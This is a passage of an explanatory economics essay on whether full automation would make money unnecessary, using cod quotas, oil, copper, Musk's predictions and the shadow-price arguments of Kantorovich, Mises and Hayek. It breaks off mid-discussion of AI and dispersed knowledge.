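# Allocating scarce natural resources in an automated economy: prices, rationing and the claim that money becomes unnecessary

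## What stays scarce when machines make everything else

Every economy has some way of deciding who gets scarce goods. In most of the world today, people buy them with money earned mostly as wages. Under full automation, machines could do all the work of production, including making and repairing machines, so no employer would need to hire anyone. Manufactured goods could become so cheap that charging for them would hardly be worth the trouble. Some people conclude that money would become unnecessary. The obvious difficulty is that machines can extract oil, rare metals and wild fish faster, but they cannot add to what nature supplies.

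Wild cod would stay scarce even if robots could build any number of fishing boats. More boats wouldn't add cod to the sea, and sending them all out would soon leave fewer. For 2027, a Norwegian-Russian group of scientists advised fleets to take at most 312,667 tonnes of Northeast Arctic cod, the Barents Sea stock, according to the Institute of Marine Research's *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* (2026). Shared equally among 8 billion people, that would be about 39 grams each for the year, including bones. Nobody can make the cod mature faster either, and they first breed at an average age of seven.

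Around Britain there is far less to share. ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, advises governments on how much their fleets can safely catch. For 2027 it advised a catch of zero in the North Sea, Irish Sea, Celtic Sea and English Channel, and at most nine tonnes around the islet of Rockall, as Cahill (2026) reported in *Scientists again advise zero cod catch in UK waters*. (For the North Sea the word "zero" simplifies a little. The Norwegian institute's own notice, Havforskningsinstituttet's *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år* (2026), describes advice in two parts, with two of the three sub-stocks below the critical level.)

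### Scarce goods and free goods

In economics, a good is scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than exists. A scarce good need not be rare. If there is enough for everyone at a price of zero, it is a free good. Scarcity is central to the definition of economics that most textbooks still use, which describes a science of "ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* (Howson, 2020) traces this definition.

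The Austrian economist Carl Menger illustrated the idea in *Principles of Economics* (1871) with a village that draws its water from a mountain stream. The stream carries 200,000 pails on a normal day and 100,000 in the worst drought, and the villagers need at most 300 pails a day. Because the stream always carries far more than they need, nobody saves water, chooses between uses for it or claims a part of the stream. Menger remarked that with goods like this "men are communists whenever possible".

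The same stream would become scarce if the village grew to half a million people, or if somebody found a profitable new use for water. Menger thought that goods tend to move in this direction as civilization advances, because populations grow, wants grow and people keep discovering new uses for things. Automation, too, might well multiply the uses of a metal even as it makes the metal cheaper to mine. Menger also noticed that a good can be free in one quality and scarce in another. In a city on a river of poor water, the river water may be free while the better spring water is scarce. Similarly, robots might one day farm as much cod as people wanted, but wild cod would remain scarce for as long as enough people preferred it.

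Menger argued that no reform could abolish property without first abolishing scarcity. When there is not enough of a good for everyone, some people's needs go unmet however society divides it. Those people have an interest in taking it from the others, so society must protect possession. This argument establishes that a scarce good needs an enforceable rule of exclusion, but not that the rule has to be private ownership with a right to sell, since rationing also limits what people may take.

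### Abundance, and why "very cheap" falls short of it

In *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), Alec Nove, an economist known for his work on the Soviet Union, defined abundance as "a sufficiency to meet requirements at zero price", with no reasonable person left wanting more. His example was water in Scotland. If everything were this abundant, he reasoned, conflict over resources would disappear, because using something for one purpose would never mean giving up another. He thought such abundance was possible for particular products but far-fetched for the world as a whole, at least over the following fifty years.

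A good can be very cheap and still be scarce. Suppose a village of 1,000 people has a machine that supplies 20,000 litres of hot water a day. At a tenth of a penny a litre, each villager buys as much as they want, which is 15 litres, and 5,000 litres are left over. If the water becomes free, people leave their taps running, somebody heats a greenhouse, and use rises to 40 litres each, twice what the machine can supply. The tiny price had been preventing the least important uses.

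The villagers could build a second machine. Hot water is a reproducible good, meaning one that people can make more of at roughly constant cost, and full automation would bring goods of this kind closest to Nove's standard. But each machine takes metal and each litre takes energy, so hot water stays cheap only while those are plentiful. "Very cheap" also differs from "enough at zero price" because a person with no income cannot pay even a tenth of a penny. If machines have ended wages, buyers need some other source of money to pay even a very low price.

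Prices can make a good look more or less scarce than it is. Menger pointed to cities that piped so much clean water to public fountains that even the poorest resident could take as much as he wanted. The water was free to users, although somebody had to build the aqueduct. In the Carpathians, by contrast, great landholders sold timber to the peasants while thousands of logs rotted in the forest every year. There was enough wood for everyone, but the landholders could charge for it because they controlled access. An owner of automated factories could do the same with goods that cost almost nothing to make, so a price does not by itself prove that a good is naturally scarce.

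Nove defines abundance as a state in which nobody seeks more of anything, "or at least of anything reproducible". Robots might plausibly deliver abundance in this qualified sense, but conflict over resources would remain, because the definition excludes cod and oil. Abundance of everything would end the conflict, but no number of robots could deliver it. Nove named oil, fish and iron ore among the resources that, on Marx's view, would no longer be scarce under socialism.

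*Abundance is Feasible*, a hostile review of his book by socialists who want a world without money, argues that every reproducible good can be plentiful but concedes an exception for land. A factory and a playing field cannot occupy the same plot, it says, so people would have to decide "consciously and democratically" how to use land. The exception is hard to confine to land, because a barrel of oil cannot fuel a ship and also become plastic. The remaining dispute is whether such choices require a price, and whether a price requires money.

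### Wages, money and prices

People often combine three different predictions, as in Elon Musk's forecast that work will become optional and money irrelevant. The first is that wages will end, because machines will do everything an employer might pay a person to do. The second is that money will end. The third and most far-reaching is that prices will end, so nobody will have to give up anything to obtain a good.

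Economists usually define money by what people use it for. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money in the modern economy*, list three functions: a store of value, which people can keep and spend later; a unit of account, in which sellers state prices and lenders record debts; and a medium of exchange, or means of payment, which people accept because they expect to pass it on. Convention partly determines how many of these functions something must serve to count as money. Banco de España's *What is money?* requires all three, whereas CORE Econ's *The financial sector* requires a store of value that people widely accept in exchange and adds that it is typically the unit of account as well.

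Money and prices can continue after wages end. The economist Radford (1945) saw this as a prisoner in a German prisoner-of-war camp. The prisoners lived on rations from their captors and on Red Cross parcels, and at first everyone's supplies were equal and regular. Hardly anyone produced anything, and Radford stressed that prisoners did not depend on their own work for necessities. They still traded food for other food and for cigarettes, and cigarettes became the camp's currency. German banknotes hardly circulated because the canteen sold so little. As in a fully automated economy, goods arrived without anybody's labour, but unlike in such an economy, nobody could order more of anything. The camp therefore shows that money does not depend on wages, but not that people would keep trading if most goods were free for the taking.

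A price can exist without money. If Robinson Crusoe gives Friday two bowls of berries for a fish, the price of a fish is two bowls of berries. McLeay and colleagues note that people once stated prices in bushels of wheat or in farm animals, and that medieval merchants traded on written promises, which their houses settled at periodic fairs, largely by cancelling debts against each other. A central planner can also calculate what one more tonne of copper would be worth to the economy (its shadow price) without charging anyone for the copper.

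Money adds convenience, which grows with the number of goods that people have to trade off against each other. Bundesbank's *What is money* gives the example of ten goods under barter, which have 45 possible exchange ratios. The general formula is n(n − 1)/2, so a hundred goods have 4,950. If one good serves as the unit of account, ten goods need only nine prices and a hundred need 99. If automation made every good but one free, people could trade the scarce good only for a later helping of the same thing, and they could manage without money quite easily. But people need at least a common unit if dozens of resources stay scarce.

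Prices may not need coins or bank deposits. McLeay and colleagues cite the economist Narayana Kocherlakota for the point that money is only necessary where there is no record of all transactions. A heavily computerized economy might keep such a record, and a purchase would then be an entry in a ledger. Alternatively, an authority might issue points, which are purchasing tokens for a particular scheme, such as a monthly allowance for fuel and fish that lapses if unused and cannot be given away. These points are a unit of account and can buy a few things, but they store no value beyond the month and are not money by Banco de España's definition. Each litre of fuel would still have a price in points, though, and the holder would still have to choose between fuel and fish.

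The three predictions differ a good deal in strength. If all prices fell to zero, there would be nothing to buy with money, so money would disappear too. Prices could still exist without money, and both could exist without wages.

### A stock that burns, a stock that lasts and a stock that breeds

Oil, metals and fish are all limited, but in physically different ways, and machines can do different things about each.

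Oil is a finite stock, so every barrel burnt this year leaves one fewer for later. Better machines may find more fields and recover a larger share of the oil in each, but total use over all time cannot exceed the amount in the ground. An allocation of oil therefore has to divide it between present and future users as well as among the people alive now.

Metals can be recycled, so the total use a tonne of copper provides depends on how much of it people recover from scrap. If they recover a fraction r each time, one tonne of newly mined metal provides 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) tonnes of use in the long run. That is two tonnes at 50% recovery, ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. Machines that sort and dismantle scrap could raise r a long way, so recycling is where automation looks most able to stretch a fixed supply. But metal in a machine that runs for twenty years isn't available until the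 machine is scrapped, and while demand grows, old scrap cannot meet all of it.

Fish replace themselves at a rate that depends on how many the fleets leave in the water. Next year's stock is this year's stock plus growth and new young fish, minus natural deaths and the catch. Unlike an oil field, a healthy stock can yield a catch every year indefinitely, but a depleted one may yield nothing for years. ICES's *Cod (Gadus morhua) in Division 7.a (Irish Sea)* (2026) projects that if nobody catches any Irish Sea cod in 2027, the weight of breeding fish will reach 3,274 tonnes in 2028, a rise of less than 0.5%. A catch of 392 tonnes would cut it by 14%. Even with no fishing in 2027, the stock will still be below the lowest of ICES's safety thresholds in 2028. Automation helps least here, and may do harm, because it mainly makes fish cheaper to catch.

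### Dividing a fixed quantity

Once people have decided how much of a resource they may take, they still have to decide who gets it. For example, The Independent reported that the 11-tonne catch of Rockall cod that ICES advised for 2026 would make about 55,000 fish suppers, or one for every 1,200 people in Britain. At the same portion size, the nine tonnes for 2027 would make 45,000 suppers for some 66 million people. There are five basic ways to hand them out.

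- By price: the seller charges the market-clearing price, at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount available, and a user needs purchasing power.
- By equal ration: everyone may have the same set quantity, whatever they would pay for more, and a user needs only to be on the register.
- By queue: the first 45,000 in line eat, and a user needs time to wait.
- By lottery: officials draw 45,000 names, and a user needs luck.
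- By official decision: somebody in authority picks the recipients, and a user needs to fit the official's criteria or win the official over.

In this extreme example, an equal ration of the nine tonnes would be about a seventh of a gram per person, too little to be useful, so a strictly equal division would have to become a lottery or a right that people can pool or sell. A queue might stop working under full automation, because people could send machines to stand in it, and the fish would go to whoever had the most machines. People can also combine the methods, for example by holding a lottery and letting the winners sell their tickets, so that price helps decide who finally gets the fish.

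None of the five removes the gap between what a scarce thing costs to obtain and what it is worth to the people who want it. When a resource is sold, the part of its price above the cost of extracting or catching it is its scarcity rent. If a robot boat lands cod at a cost of £2 a kilogram and the permitted catch sells for £10 a kilogram, the scarcity rent is £8. If better robots then cut the cost to 50 pence while the permitted catch and demand stay the same, the price stays at £10 and the rent rises to £9.50. The saving goes to whoever holds the right to fish, because buyers still pay £10.

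Taking the fish off the market changes who receives that value. If officials hand out the cod at its original cost of £2 a kilogram, each recipient gains £8 a kilogram. If they sell it at £2 on a first-come, first-served basis, people will keep joining the queue until the time they spend waiting is worth about £8 a kilogram, which cancels the gain.

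## The case that abundance makes money unnecessary

People who expect money to disappear think machines will supply nearly everything, and that sharing out what stays scarce, such as the last wild cod, will be a small exception. The best-known of them is Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX. He made the prediction repeatedly between November 2025 and October 2026, but the details changed. The replacement he expects for money matters most for oil and metals.

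### Musk's argument

In November 2025 the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath asked Musk on a podcast what money would become. Musk said it "disappears as a concept", according to the transcript by Singju Post (2025). He thinks of money as a "database for labor allocation", a record that lets its holder direct other people's work. A trillion dollars would be useless on a desert island, he said, because there would be nobody to hire. If robots and AI can satisfy all human needs, he argues, nobody has to direct other people's work, and money has no purpose. He expects this to happen when robots mine the materials for chips, solar panels and more robots, completing the production cycle without people.

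By July 2026 Elon Musk had put a date on his prediction, telling The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that "Money won't matter in 2036" (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). He reasoned that people want money for food, housing, transport and entertainment, and asked, if machines supply more of these than anyone could consume, "what do you need money for in that case?"

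People use money to get goods and labour, and Musk expects machines to make the goods plentiful and the labour unnecessary. But people also use money to divide up things that nobody's labour made. Two castaways with one small spring would have to allocate its water even if neither of them did any work. Radford's prisoners of war hardly produced anything, yet they still needed a currency.

Housing shows most clearly that land would stay scarce even if robots did the building. In *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, Royle (2025) asked who would get the larger home in the better location if money disappeared. In September 2026, Musk told China Media Group, a state broadcaster, that "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). Robots could certainly do the construction, but a castle with one hectare of grounds for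 each of 8 billion people would take up more than half of the Earth's land, even counting Antarctica.

The date is the weakest part of the prediction, but the argument could still be right if the robots came in 2056. Fore notes that Musk has kept pushing his timeline back, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, points to repeated production delays with Tesla's humanoid robot.

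### Cheques, kilowatts and mass

Musk qualified his prediction when he told Minton Beddoes, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure", and he proposed that the US Treasury send people cheques. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in January he had described the income he has in mind as a universal "you can have whatever you want" income. The cheques are consistent with his prediction only if they stop by 2036, because if they continue, people will still be paying for things.

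Minton Beddoes objected that printing cheques causes inflation. Musk answered that inflation is just the ratio of money to goods and services, so if output grows faster than the money supply, prices fall. Suppose the money supply doubles while the output of manufactured goods rises by 1,000%, the figure he used, to eleven times its old level. If people spend money as quickly as before and divide it between goods in the same proportions, manufactured goods will cost 2/11 of their old price, a fall of 82%. But if the cod catch hasn't grown, people will spend twice as much on the same amount of fish, so cod will double in price and become eleven times as expensive relative to manufactured goods. The price of cod can therefore rise even if Musk is right that prices will fall on average.

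Musk concedes more when he talks about energy. On Kamath's podcast he called energy "the true currency" because no government can create it by passing a law. Kamath objected that solar satellites would make energy free as well, so it could not store wealth. Musk replied that people can't really store wealth anyway and can only accumulate numbers in a database that influence what others do.

In February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the future system would use "Just mass and energy" instead of dollars (Sen, *In Musk We Trust?*, 2026). He repeated the idea in June, in a statement quoted in Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026). In another post, described in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Economy Will Be Measured in Energy, Not Money*, he treated energy and mass as separate scarcities. He added that only a small share of the solar system's atoms lie outside the Sun and could serve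 as building material.

Elon Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, in October 2026 that money would become unimportant but that currency would still exist, measured in physical units such as power, mass and energy (РИА Новости, *Маск заявил, что традиционные деньги в будущем потеряют значение*, 2026). A Chinese digest of the conversation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), links the failure of conventional money to the moment when production outgrows the limits of the Earth's surface.

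A currency measured in kilowatt-hours is still a unit of account. If a tonne of copper costs a certain number of kilowatt-hours, copper has a price. Musk is therefore predicting that wages and dollars will disappear but physical resources will still have prices.

One possible answer is Musk's remark to Isaacson that people confuse the allocation of resources with personal consumption, which soon reaches a limit. Factories and data centres might pay each other in energy while households took what they wanted. That could work for chairs, but it's harder to see how it would work for copper or fuel if households and data centres needed the same tonne. Musk expects machines to use a great deal. He told Kamath that once AI runs out of things to do for people, it will do things for AI and robots.

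### Banks, Fresco and Bastani

Musk's favourite picture of this future comes from the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Banks's essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994) describes a society in which machines do the manufacturing and human work is hard to tell from play. Banks also believed that a planned economy could be more productive than a market and morally better, so in the Culture, artificial intelligences called Minds still allocate resources.

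Banks imagined a society that uses materials sparingly. Most of its people live on the inside of enormous rings, and he estimated that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with twenty times the Earth's surface area. Comets, asteroids and dust clouds could supply the matter, so nobody would have to take a planet apart. The society's starships run on an "energy grid" between universes, and Banks admitted that he had no idea what it was.

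The American designer Jacque Fresco proposed a "resource-based economy" in *The Best That Money Can't Buy* (2002) and through his organisation, the Venus Project. The world's resources would belong to everyone, and people would obtain goods without money, credit or barter. Sunlight, wind, tides and underground heat would supply the energy. Computers would keep a worldwide inventory of minerals, designers would make products that last and are easy to recycle, and researchers would look for substitutes for anything in short supply. Even with such an inventory, two projects might need the same copper. Fresco expected the scientific method to settle such cases, but it can do so only if the parties already agree on what the copper is for.

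In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani expected solar power to become almost free as panels got cheaper, and meat grown from cells to replace livestock. He devoted a chapter to minerals, in which he accepted that the Earth's supply is finite and looked to asteroids for more. His abundance of metals therefore depends on spaceflight, as Musk's seems to. In the meantime, he would keep money but make services such as housing, transport, health care and education free to use.

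### Three premises

Taken together, these writers' answers to resource scarcity make an argument with three premises.

1. People's wants for material goods level off.
2. Cheap energy and machine labour make it possible to use poor ores and to replace whatever runs short.
3. Whatever stays scarce after that is too minor to be worth keeping money for.

Wants probably level off for food, chairs and hot water. Musk's example is that people can only eat so much. But when Kamath asked him what people would compete for once everyone had enough, Musk said he was not exactly sure. Someone who wants the house with the best view, or wild cod because farmed cod is common, will still want it when goods in general become plentiful. Machines may also use the same materials for purposes of their own, so money becomes unnecessary only if total demand from people and machines, at a price of zero, levels off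 below what the world can supply.

The claim that the remaining scarcities are minor is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. Money depends on banks, tax offices and courts, which take a lot of work to maintain. If wild cod and a few good views were the only scarce things left, a society might reasonably allocate them by lottery and stop using money.

Oil could be a minor part of the economy and still be indispensable to someone with no substitute. If every reproducible good were free, all remaining spending would go to scarce goods, however few there were. Whether people then wanted a currency would depend on how many scarce goods there were and how much people's wants differed. In Banks's *Look to Windward*, citizens of a moneyless society barter for concert tickets.

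### A million watts each

The energy premise is the only one that numbers can support. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has studied how an AI-run economy might develop, estimated how much solar power the Earth could provide per person. His estimate is the best quantitative support for the claim that money would disappear, though he was not making that claim himself.

About 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Shulman supposed that people could harvest 5% or 10% of it. Five per cent, divided among 8 billion people, comes to 1.09 million watts each. This supports his figure of about a million watts per person, roughly 400 times what people use now.

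A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a human body on about 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, a million watts per person would run either 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 human-sized robots. Shulman valued the brains' work at more than $50 billion a year per person at today's high-end wages. His starting figure of $100 an hour, over 8,760 hours a year, gives $44 billion, but the difference hardly weakens his argument.

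Land is more of a problem. Averaged over day and night, all seasons and all latitudes, about 185 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth's surface. A panel that converts a quarter of this yields 46 watts per square metre, so a million watts per person would take nearly 2.2 hectares of panels each. The Earth has less than 1.9 hectares of land per person. Shulman did specify very efficient panels, and people could float some on the sea or put them in orbit, but his million watts is closer to a physical limit than to a realistic target. Covering a more cautious 5% of the land would give about 43,000 watts per person, still about 17 times present use.

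Even at the ceiling, energy would not be a free good. Shulman also noted that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy. He imagined people building more panels and computers until the next one was no longer worth its cost, so they would still weigh the price of energy even when it was enormously plentiful.

### Khosla's condition

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, replied to Musk's 2036 prediction that money will stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He linked to his 2024 essay "AI: Dystopia or Utopia?", which warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability. He thinks AI could produce enough for everyone to live comfortably, but elected officials would have to be willing to redistribute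 it. He proposes doing this through a universal basic income, which would still be paid in money.

Politics could block abundance by stopping people from building things, or by letting owners keep what the machines produce. Shulman argues that if the United States refused to allow the factories and power plants, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow them and multiply its income a hundredfold, which would put pressure on other countries to follow. This argument doesn't address ownership, because the country that built the factories would have no particular reason to give their output away.

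Ownership matters most for natural resources. If a factory owner charges too much, a competitor can build another factory, but nobody can create another Barents Sea. The savings from better robots go to whoever holds the licence or the mine, so automation gives these holders more to lose from free access. The economist Ioana Marinescu, whom Rogelberg quotes, worries that people who gain from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Musk told Minton Beddoes that he expects to pay many trillions in tax and is fine with that.

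### What would have to be true for oil, metals and fish

For oil, the argument depends mainly on cheap energy. A barrel holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours, and chemical plants can make equivalent fuel from water and carbon dioxide. If the process wastes half the energy, each barrel takes 3,400 kilowatt-hours to make. People now use nearly five barrels each per year, so replacing them all would take about 17,000 kilowatt-hours per person, close to four-fifths of current energy use. If solar panels covered 5% of the land, making this fuel would take less than 5% of their output. Liquid fuel would then be a reproducible good, and the amount of oil left underground would matter much less. Fuel would still have a price unless energy was also free, which would require demand for energy to level off among machines as well as people.

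Metals are a harder case, because energy can extract copper but cannot make it. Ordinary rock contains about 60 grams of copper per tonne, far less than any ore mined today. Suppose robots spend 1,000 kilowatt-hours on each tonne of rock, a deliberately generous allowance, and recover half of the copper. The world mines about three kilograms of copper per person per year. Getting that much from ordinary rock would take 100 tonnes of it and 100,000 kilowatt-hours per person each year. This is nearly five times today's energy use per person, about a quarter of the output from 5% of the land, and just over 1% of Shulman's million watts.

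With enough energy, copper would not run out in any ordinary sense, but those robots would be crushing 800 billion tonnes of rock a year just to match today's use. If demand kept doubling, the amount of rock would double too, and recycling could not make up the shortfall. Cheap energy is therefore enough for metals only if total demand also levels off, and Musk's expectation that machines will go on building for machines points to continued growth. His remark about how few atoms lie outside the Sun suggests that he sees the difficulty.

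Abundant energy hardly helps with wild fish. A million watts per person would not add a tonne to the permitted catch of Barents Sea cod. If everybody liked farmed or cell-grown cod just as well, few people would care who got the wild ones. If they did care, the argument would rest entirely on the claim that wild fish are too minor to need money. That is fairly plausible for a society with plenty of other food. A lottery could distribute 39-gram portions without money, although someone would have to stop other robot boats from fishing.

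## The case that scarce resources still need prices

A lottery can share out portions of cod without money partly because a portion of cod has only one use, but most natural resources have several. Before anyone can hold a lottery for hospital scanners or vehicles, somebody has to decide how much metal goes into each. Economists have shown that a plan that makes the best use of a scarce resource normally implies a price for it, even if nobody uses money.

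### A price that nobody charges

Suppose a fully automated community has 100 units of metal for building medical scanners, which take 2 units each, and vehicles, which take 1. The members have voted that each scanner is worth 10 and each vehicle 3, on a non-monetary scale. They want 30 scanners and 80 vehicles, and any more would be worth nothing to them. Robots do the building, so metal is the only limit.

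Making all the scanners would take 60 units of metal and making all the vehicles would take 80, but the community has only 100, so it is 40 units short. A scanner adds 5 in value for each unit of metal and a vehicle adds 3, so the scanners come first. The best plan is to make all 30 scanners with 60 units and 40 vehicles with the remaining 40, for a total value of 420.

One more unit of metal would allow one more vehicle and raise the total by 3 to 423, so the shadow price of metal is 3. This is true even if nobody pays for anything. It means that anyone who takes a unit of metal for another purpose leaves the community with one fewer vehicle.

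The shadow price changes with the supply. If the community had fewer than 60 units, one more would make half a scanner, and the shadow price would be 5. With 140 units or more, it would be zero, and metal would be a free good. But with 139 units, over 99% of the metal the community could use, it would still be 3, the same as with 100. In a real economy, where people want some vehicles more than others, the price would fall more gradually, but it would reach zero only once there was enough metal for the least important use.

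The price also saves a lot of work. Suppose someone proposes a drone that takes 4 units of metal and is worth 11. At 3 a unit, the metal costs 12, so the community should refuse. Checking the full plan would give the same answer, since the 4 units would otherwise make four vehicles worth 12 in total, but the proposer needs to know only the price.

Shadow prices also account for the whole value of the plan. A scanner worth 10 uses metal worth 6, which leaves 4. The community would gain the same 4 if it found a use for a thirty-first scanner, because building it would add 10 and displace two vehicles worth 6 in total. A hundred units of metal at 3 each and 30 scanners at 4 each come to 420, which is the value of everything the plan produces.

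### The plywood problem

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich reached the general result in the late 1930s, starting from a problem in plywood production. In 1937 engineers from the Plywood Trust asked him how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines. Each machine peeled each kind at a different speed, and the engineers wanted as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, points out that the problem contained no prices, costs or profits.

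Gardner gives a smaller version with two machines and two kinds of wood, called pine and birch here. In a day, the first machine can peel 10 units of either kind, and the second can peel 20 units of pine or 40 of birch. The factory wants equal amounts of each. The best plan runs the first machine on pine all day and splits the second machine's day equally between pine and birch, which yields 20 units of each.

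Suppose the manager gives each operator a price list and tells them to maximize the value of what they peel. If pine and birch have the same price, the second operator peels only birch, and the factory gets at most 10 units of pine. If pine is priced at twice as much as birch, the first operator chooses pine and the second produces the same value with either, so he can peel whatever is missing. Only this two-to-one ratio fits the best plan. It follows from the problem's only inputs, which were the machine speeds and the mix of wood the factory wanted.

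Kantorovich proved that numbers like these, which he called resolving multipliers, exist for every optimal plan of this kind. In *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Tjalling Koopmans (1975), who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics with Kantorovich, reduced the relation between plans and prices to four rules. Every process in use makes zero profit, no available process would make a positive profit, any good left partly unused has a price of zero, and no good has a negative price. By the third rule, metal becomes free once the community has more than 140 units.

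The proof requires that production can expand or shrink smoothly without gaining from sheer size. Suppose the community has only 50 units of metal. It wants 80 vehicles as before, and it could also use a bridge that takes 60 units and is worth 200, though half a bridge is worth nothing. Its best plan is to make 50 vehicles, but no price of metal leads to that plan. At 3.33 a unit or less, the bridge looks worth building, and its builders ask for more metal than exists. At any higher price, nobody wants metal. Koopmans called this kind of problem the most conspicuous limitation of the theory, referring to industries where large plants are more productive than small ones. An automated economy might well have many such industries.

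Soviet planners at first made little use of Kantorovich's result. He wrote to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, to suggest reforming its prices, and Gosplan replied that no reform was necessary. A railway-car factory in Leningrad halved its scrap metal by applying his methods, but the region's steelworks had been relying on that scrap, so party officials summoned Kantorovich to answer a charge of sabotage.

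Kantorovich's work on natural resources bears most directly on a world without money. Soviet planners had treated land, water and forests as free goods because the state owned them and had nobody to pay. Kantorovich calculated multipliers for them and found that the resources still had a value in the plan, because using them in one place meant doing without them in another. Gardner reports that Kantorovich counted the adoption of this reform among his greatest successes.

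### What a machine-made machine costs

Musk expects money to lose its purpose once robots mine the materials and build the next robots. The zero-profit rule shows what those robots would cost. Suppose that making one machine wears out a fifth of an existing machine and uses one unit of ore. No human does any work, nobody charges interest, and competition keeps profits at zero. If p is the price of a machine, measured in units of ore, then

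p = p/5 + 1, so p = 1.25.

Tracing the ore back through the generations of machines gives the same figure. The new machine contains one unit. Making it wore out a fifth of a machine, which contained a fifth of a unit. Making that fifth wore out machinery containing a twenty-fifth of a unit, and so on. The series 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … adds up to 1.25.

The machine still has a price even though this calculation includes no labour. That price is 1.25 units of ore, so if a unit of ore is worth 3, the machine is worth 3.75. If ore is a free good, so is the machine. Interest of 10% on everything that goes into the machine would raise its price to 1.41 units of ore.

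Better engineering lowers the figure. If making a machine wore out only a tenth of another, it would take 1.11 units of ore in total, and halving the ore that goes directly into the new machine would reduce that to 0.56. Even without these improvements, making a chair from plentiful wood might wear out only a thousandth of a machine. One unit of ore would then cover 800 chairs, and a society might reasonably decide not to charge for them. The calculation is therefore compatible with much of what Musk predicts about ordinary household goods, but it conflicts with his reasoning, because the price of an automated good depends on the resources in it and can stay well above zero even when nobody has worked to make it.

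If ore were the only scarce resource, keeping accounts would be easy, because people could compare any two goods by their ore content. Once energy or land is scarce as well, they need to know how much ore a kilowatt-hour or an acre is worth.

### Comparing ways to make the same thing

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises based his attack on socialist planning on the lack of such exchange rates. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he granted that the planners might know exactly what people wanted. People can see without calculation that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and they can decide whether they would rather have the wine or 500 hectolitres of oil. The difficulty begins when the planners choose how to produce these goods, because there are usually many ways to do so, each with a different mix of materials.

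Mises's main example was a railway. A new line makes transport cheaper, but building it uses up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Without a common unit for all of these, Mises argued, nobody can work out whether the line saves more than it costs. Robots would face the same problem. Suppose they can build a line through a hill or around it. The tunnel would need 500 extra tonnes of steel, while trains on the longer route would burn 20,000 extra barrels of fuel over the life of the line. The tunnel is the better choice only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 40 barrels of fuel, and the robots could not work that out from the quantities alone, however exactly they measured them.

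Many socialists of the time wanted to use hours of labour as the common unit. Mises responded with an example of two goods, P and Q, made from the same raw material, which takes one hour per unit to extract. P needs two units of the material and eight more hours of work, while Q needs one unit and nine more hours. Both take ten hours in total, so they have the same cost when measured in labour. But P uses twice as much of the material, so its real cost is higher if the material's natural supply is limited.

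Full automation makes this objection much stronger. When machines do everything, P, Q and every other good take zero hours of labour, so labour accounts no longer show any difference between them, even though P still uses twice as much material as Q. Musk describes money as a database for allocating labour. In a fully automated economy that database would be empty, but the economy could still run short of copper.

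Mises went further and claimed that a common unit could come only from a market in which private owners traded the means of production. This was logically wrong, and he came close to seeing it when he allowed that planners might value a machine or a mine "by calculating the consequence of its withdrawal", which is essentially a shadow price. He thought planners could never express such values on a single scale, but Kantorovich's multipliers do so without any trade or private property. However, someone must have all the data and a settled ranking of final goods to calculate them, so Mises could still be right about what planners can do in practice.

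Mises also thought that state enterprises would stagnate because their managers had no personal stake in the results. If machines do the managing, this objection applies only to the people who set the machines' goals. He conceded that a static economy, in which the same events recurred forever, could do without calculation by repeating last year's plan. But automation gives no reason to expect a static economy. Mines would still run down, fish stocks would still fluctuate, and people would still invent new uses for metal.

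### Knowledge that nobody holds in full

In the metal example, the community knew how much metal it had, how much each product needed and what each was worth. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek thought such examples assume away the main difficulty. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the data are never "given" to a single mind. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is leaving half empty, which machine is idle and which warehouse has spare stock. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but it gets lost when officials compile statistics, because they have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

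Prices allow people to act on facts they don't know. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The users of tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise as well. In the metal example, if a mine closed and the supply fell from 100 units to 50, the price would rise from 3 to 5. A vehicle worth 3 would then be worth less than its metal, so the vehicle makers would stop production without having to know about the mine or the hospitals, and all the metal would go to scanners.

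Hayek thought prices were needed partly because knowledge is scattered, but he also accepted that even one mind that knew everything could manage only by attaching "to each kind of scarce resource a numerical index" and consulting it whenever something changed. Kantorovich had proved much the same thing in Leningrad six years earlier, though neither side of the Western debate knew of his work. An AI that knew everything would therefore still calculate with prices, though it might not reveal them.

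Whether any AI could know enough is more contested. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it turns local know-how into transferable data and can process far more data than any human manager. They model a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés. As long as only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the company does best if each manager owns their café, because managers put more effort into learning about their customers when they could keep running the café without headquarters.

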